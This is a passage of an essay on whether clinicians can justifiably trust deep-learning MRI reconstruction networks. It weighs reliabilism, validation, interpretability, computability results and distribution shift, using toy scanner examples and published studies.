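These cases show that trust can be justified without an explanation, and that a plausible explanation is not enough to justify it. They give less support for trusting reconstruction networks, which lack the kind of evidence that exists for aspirin and lithium. None of the hospital studies reliably measured how often the software erases or invents lesions. The comparison with drugs also understates the case for explanation, because the physics of a scanner is much better understood than the body. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about which images are plausible for the next patient.

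Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the reliance on results into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a program's result if the program is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data;
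- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of a model or an artefact of how someone built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert judgement, which is probably the weakest of the four for reconstruction. In the Bern study, readers rated nearly all the accelerated sequences at least as good as the standard ones, although most had new artefacts.

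They also argue against transparency. Researchers usually explain a network by writing a second program, which produces something like a heatmap or a decision tree. People then need a reason to believe that the second program describes the network correctly, and a third program to explain the second would only raise the same question. This is a good objection to heatmaps, but it does not apply to explanations that people can derive from a design themselves. Anyone can check the three-pixel proof line by line, or see from the E2E-VarNet's formula that whatever appears at a skipped position in k-space comes from the learned part.

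Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about whether reliabilism requires transparency. In their abstract, they present it as a view that "does not require transparency", but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In the commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several commentators doubted whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

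Their separation of belief from action is more convincing. Two doctors may both believe a program that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One gives antibiotics at once, and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Similarly, a radiologist may be justified in believing that a reconstruction is probably right and still order a complete scan, because a missed tumour would be far worse than more time in the scanner.

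Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients, and they recommend careful validation instead. Validation has a similar limit. If it shows that a network erases 1% of lesions, a doctor can be 99% confident that the network would preserve a given lesion, but this figure is the same for every patient in the group and doesn't identify those whose lesions would be erased.

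*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply published in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations only approximate what a black box does. It argues that they can still improve users' understanding, make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. User studies have so far found mixed results on accuracy. Unfamiliar data are a particular worry. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) observes that people often turn to such explanations to restore confidence when conditions change, even though the explanations are unstable and only partly faithful to the model.

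### Running a model and looking inside it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than the other critics, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient.

The argument treats trust as a contract. The contract specifies the data on which the user wants the model to work, the tasks it has to perform and a rule for what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

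P( success on the contract | evidence about the model's behaviour )

Shen ranks people's access to a model in four levels. At level 0, they don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it reaches its results. Shen's short proof that level 2 is enough for trust is that whoever can run the model on any data and task can find out how it behaves on the data and tasks in the contract.

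This assumes too much for reconstruction. A hospital can run a network on any k-space data it has, but grading the output requires the true image, and so a complete scan of each patient. If each of the six kinds of shift had two settings, a test with 1,000 patients for every combination would need 64,000 complete scans, more than seven times as many as fastMRI contains. Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous. Where samples from the contract are unavailable, users have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and an explanation might help them do so.

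To show that looking inside is not enough, Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." The warning also applies to basis pursuit. If a programmer mistyped one of the sums as x₁ + x₃, the program would be wrong even though the proof was correct, and a single test image might reveal the mistake.

Shen's position is closer to the case for explanation than it first appears, because Shen accepts some functional explanations as evidence and mainly denies that trust requires examining the mechanism. For Shen, evidence about a model's behaviour may include mathematical results about its design, which people can obtain without running it. One of Shen's examples is a model with a built-in physics engine, whose decisions will always be consistent with the physics the engine describes. The three-pixel proof would also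 count as evidence of this kind.

Shen also grants that examining a model's internal workings is especially good at finding failures. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon that often lies next to it. Anyone who discovers this knows that the classifier will do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon, even without testing it on any. Proving that a model will succeed is much harder, because finding dozens of sensible-looking steps does not rule out a bad one.

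### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts that explanations of black boxes are weak, but concludes that medicine and other high-stakes fields should replace black boxes with models that people can read from the start. In a passage that Shen quotes, Rudin writes that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model", since a perfect explanation would be the model itself. The philosopher Grote argues that opacity matters because it may undermine performance on new cases and cooperation between clinicians and machines. Grote also favours interpretability by design, considering it a more promising remedy than reliabilism or explanations added afterwards.

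Rudin is right that an explanation shorter than the model will usually be imperfect, but an imperfect explanation can justify trust if its error has a known limit. Let f be a network and g a readable formula that approximates it. For a patient with true image x and measurements y, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(y) − x‖ ≤ ‖g(y) − x‖ + ‖f(y) − g(y)‖

If someone proved that the formula is always within 0.05 of the truth and that the network is always within 0.01 of the formula, the network would always be within 0.06 of the truth. No one has proved either for a network in clinical use. The patch formula is the closest candidate for g, but its agreement with networks has been tested, not proved, and was weakest for new images with little noise.

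Readable models also have drawbacks. Durán and Jongsma ask whether building interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Shen argues that a black box is more trustworthy than a transparent model if it fulfils a contract better. By that standard, the E2E-VarNet is preferable to TV on familiar scans, but the ranking depends on the contract. TV did better when Nagler and colleagues changed only the direction of the recorded lines. Their separate tuning helped TV, but its formula also gives a reason to expect the result. The sampling pattern enters the formula only through the forward model A, which the software replaces for each scan, whereas the network's weights still reflected the old pattern.

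Even a transparent model can mislead its users. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports on a talk by Ghassemi, who described an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors from a transparent model than the same errors from a black box.

The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds compelling reasons against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Reconstruction fits neither description well because a radiologist makes the diagnosis, so the network does not act alone, but nobody supervises the step from k-space to image.

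### Algorithmic transparency and computability

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) argue in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* that basis pursuit cannot be fully transparent on a digital computer, although it seems to be the kind of readable method that Rudin recommends. They start from algorithmic transparency, the legal and social principle that lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected should be able to see the factors that determine a result.

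They then state part of the principle mathematically. A digital computer can handle a number like π only through approximations, and there are many for each number. An implementation is transparent, in their sense, if its result depends only on the numbers in the problem and not on which approximations the computer receives. They show that a transparent and correct program exists exactly when the problem is computable, meaning that some program can approximate the right answer to any requested precision.

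Basis pursuit fails this test. Boche and colleagues prove that no digital program can, for every forward model and set of measurements, approximate to any desired precision an image that basis pursuit would choose. (If several images tie, basis pursuit may choose any of them.) They show that such a program could be used to answer a question that no program can answer.

The three-pixel scanner is a simpler example of the difficulty. Suppose its sensitivity to the middle pixel is s, so that it records x₁ + s·x₂ and s·x₂ + x₃, and both readings are 10. The image (10, 0, 10), with only the outer pixels lit, fits the data and has a total of 20. The image (0, 10/s, 0), with only the middle pixel lit, also fits and has a total of 10/s. Basis pursuit returns the image with the smaller total, which is the middle pixel if s is slightly above 0.5 and the outer pair if s is slightly below.

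If s is exactly 0.5, the program receives increasingly accurate approximations of 0.5 and must eventually stop and answer. Suppose it stops after 20 digits. Those digits also fit values of s slightly above and below 0.5, for which the right answers are practically (0, 20, 0) and (10, 0, 10). These answers are 24.5 apart, so whatever the program returns is at least 12.2 from one of them. A program that detected such cases and warned the user would be a good second best, but according to Boche and colleagues, no digital program can do this for inverse problems in general.

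They contrast this with an idealised analog machine that stores and compares real numbers exactly. Such a machine could solve basis pursuit for images with real pixel values. It is unclear whether anyone could build one, because noise in physical processes interferes with exact calculation.

The result has narrower consequences for hospitals than the word "transparency" suggests. It concerns a single program for all possible scanners, and Boche and colleagues say that a narrower range of problems may be solvable. In this example, there is no tie if s is 0.7, and an ordinary laptop will find the answer. When s is close to 0.5, the main obstacle is calibration. Engineers measure a scanner's sensitivity to a few digits at best, so even a computer that calculated exactly would return an answer that depended on the calibration error. Because the two images fit the data about equally well, another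 measurement would help the hospital more than a more exact computer would.

Boche and colleagues prove that a trained network made of the usual building blocks is computable. Oddly, their definition therefore counts running the E2E-VarNet as transparent, although nobody understands its 30 million weights, but excludes basis pursuit, which can be written on one line. They call their condition a minimum requirement for algorithmic transparency, and their theorem is about what computers can calculate, not what people can understand. They also accept that people may adopt AI without such guarantees, for instance if self-driving cars reduced accidents.

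### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust on unfamiliar scans

Goldman and Tsotsos describe two ways a model can earn trust. Intrinsic trust is trust in the model's decision process, which the model earns if that process matches people's idea of what it should be, for example by recognising a banana from its yellow colour and curved shape. Extrinsic trust is trust in how people tested the model, and it requires a rigorous test that covers the conditions of use. Either kind is warranted only if the model's ability causes it. Trust that comes from an attractive user interface is unwarranted even if the model is good.

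Extrinsic trust is limited to the conditions of the test. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) includes such limits in its definition of trust as a four-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns lent a car to a friend who had earned a licence in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts the friend to drive alone, but only near home. By the same reasoning, Deep J-Sense can be trusted on the kind of knee scan it was trained on, where it did well, but not on fat-suppressed knee scans, where it failed.

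Context creates a difficulty for reliabilism that philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose 90% of a hospital's knee scans are ordinary and 10% are fat-suppressed, and a network succeeds on 99% of the ordinary scans but only 20% of the fat-suppressed ones. "Reconstructing knees with this network" then succeeds 91% of the time and looks reliable, whereas "reconstructing fat-suppressed knees with this network" does not. Both descriptions apply to the reconstruction of a fat-suppressed scan. The narrower one is clearly the better guide here, but narrow descriptions have few past cases behind them, and a description specific to a new scanner has none. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability varies between institutions, citing Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

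*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) applies reliabilism to the doctor's belief that a system is trustworthy. On this view, the belief is justified only if the doctor formed it in a reliable way. Inferring good performance on new kinds of scan from a good score on familiar ones is not reliable. For example, the two versions of Deep J-Sense could not be distinguished by their scores on familiar scans.

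Intrinsic trust is subjective, as Goldman and Tsotsos admit, because people differ in what they consider a reasonable process. Surgeons, for example, once found the theory behind radical mastectomy reasonable. In reconstruction it is hard even to say what a reasonable process would look like, because no human expert turns k-space into images by eye. Physics can help by specifying what an image must satisfy to fit the measurements, but it does not determine how a network should fill in what the measurements leave undetermined.

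How well an explanation holds up under distribution shift depends on how researchers obtained it. If they found it by comparing a formula or a heatmap with the network on familiar scans, then, like a test score, it may not hold for other scans. An explanation proved from the network's design holds wherever the proof's assumptions do. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a model predicts well, that its explanation is faithful, that users understand it and that patients benefit. Under distribution shift, researchers need to collect new evidence of faithfulness as well as accuracy.

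Even a complete and proven explanation cannot restore information that the scanner never recorded, as the two-pixel network shows. But it can identify patients for whom the method must fail. In the three-pixel case, these include everyone with two bright outer pixels, and a test would miss the problem if it included no such patients. A hospital that knew this could record another sum, such as x₁ + x₃, for patients likely to have two spots. This is the clearest case of an explanation providing something that a test may not, and it more readily justifies distrusting the method for particular patients than trusting it for all of them.

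### A method, an image and a developer

Trust in a reconstruction method is an expectation about its results across many patients, which differs from a doctor's trust in one patient's image. A method that is right for 99 patients in 100 still produces a wrong image for the remaining patient.

It is also possible to justify trust in an image without trusting the method at all. Assume that all plausible images satisfy ‖x − x′‖ ≤ D ‖A(x − x′)‖, the condition from compressed sensing, and that the noise is at most ε. If a returned image z is plausible and fits the data to within ε, its predicted measurements differ from those of the true image x by at most 2ε, so

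‖z − x‖ ≤ 2Dε

This bound does not depend on the network. If every patient's true image has at most one bright pixel, then an image with one bright pixel that matches both sums exactly is correct, however it was produced. Explaining the network would add nothing to the justification here, which comes from the physics of the scanner and knowledge of which images are plausible. That knowledge is missing for accelerated scans of real patients.

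Kearns describes the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. People may feel betrayed when someone violates their trust, but if they merely relied on something, they can only be disappointed. By this distinction, a hospital can trust a manufacturer, which could betray it, but can only rely on the software. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, discusses "indirect trust" in an AI system, which rests on trust in the people who develop and regulate it. The interviewees considered this important but also wanted to be able to trust the tools' performance.

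Shen divides the relationship between a developer and a user into three parts: the developer's judgement of the software, the user's judgement of it, and the user's decision whether to trust the developer. The two may judge the software differently because they have seen different evidence. A manufacturer knows which anatomies, contrasts and scanners its training data covered, while a hospital knows which patients it will scan. A list of the training conditions would let the hospital see which of its scans fall outside them, even though it would not explain how the network works.

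*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that experts agreed only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted, and Shen asks developers to describe their models' weaknesses as well as their strengths. Siemens Healthineers did this when it advised users that Deep Resolve may blur detail at high acceleration. The advice gives radiologists a reason to check smooth regions more carefully. It also makes the product sound less impressive, which is a modest reason to believe the company on this point.
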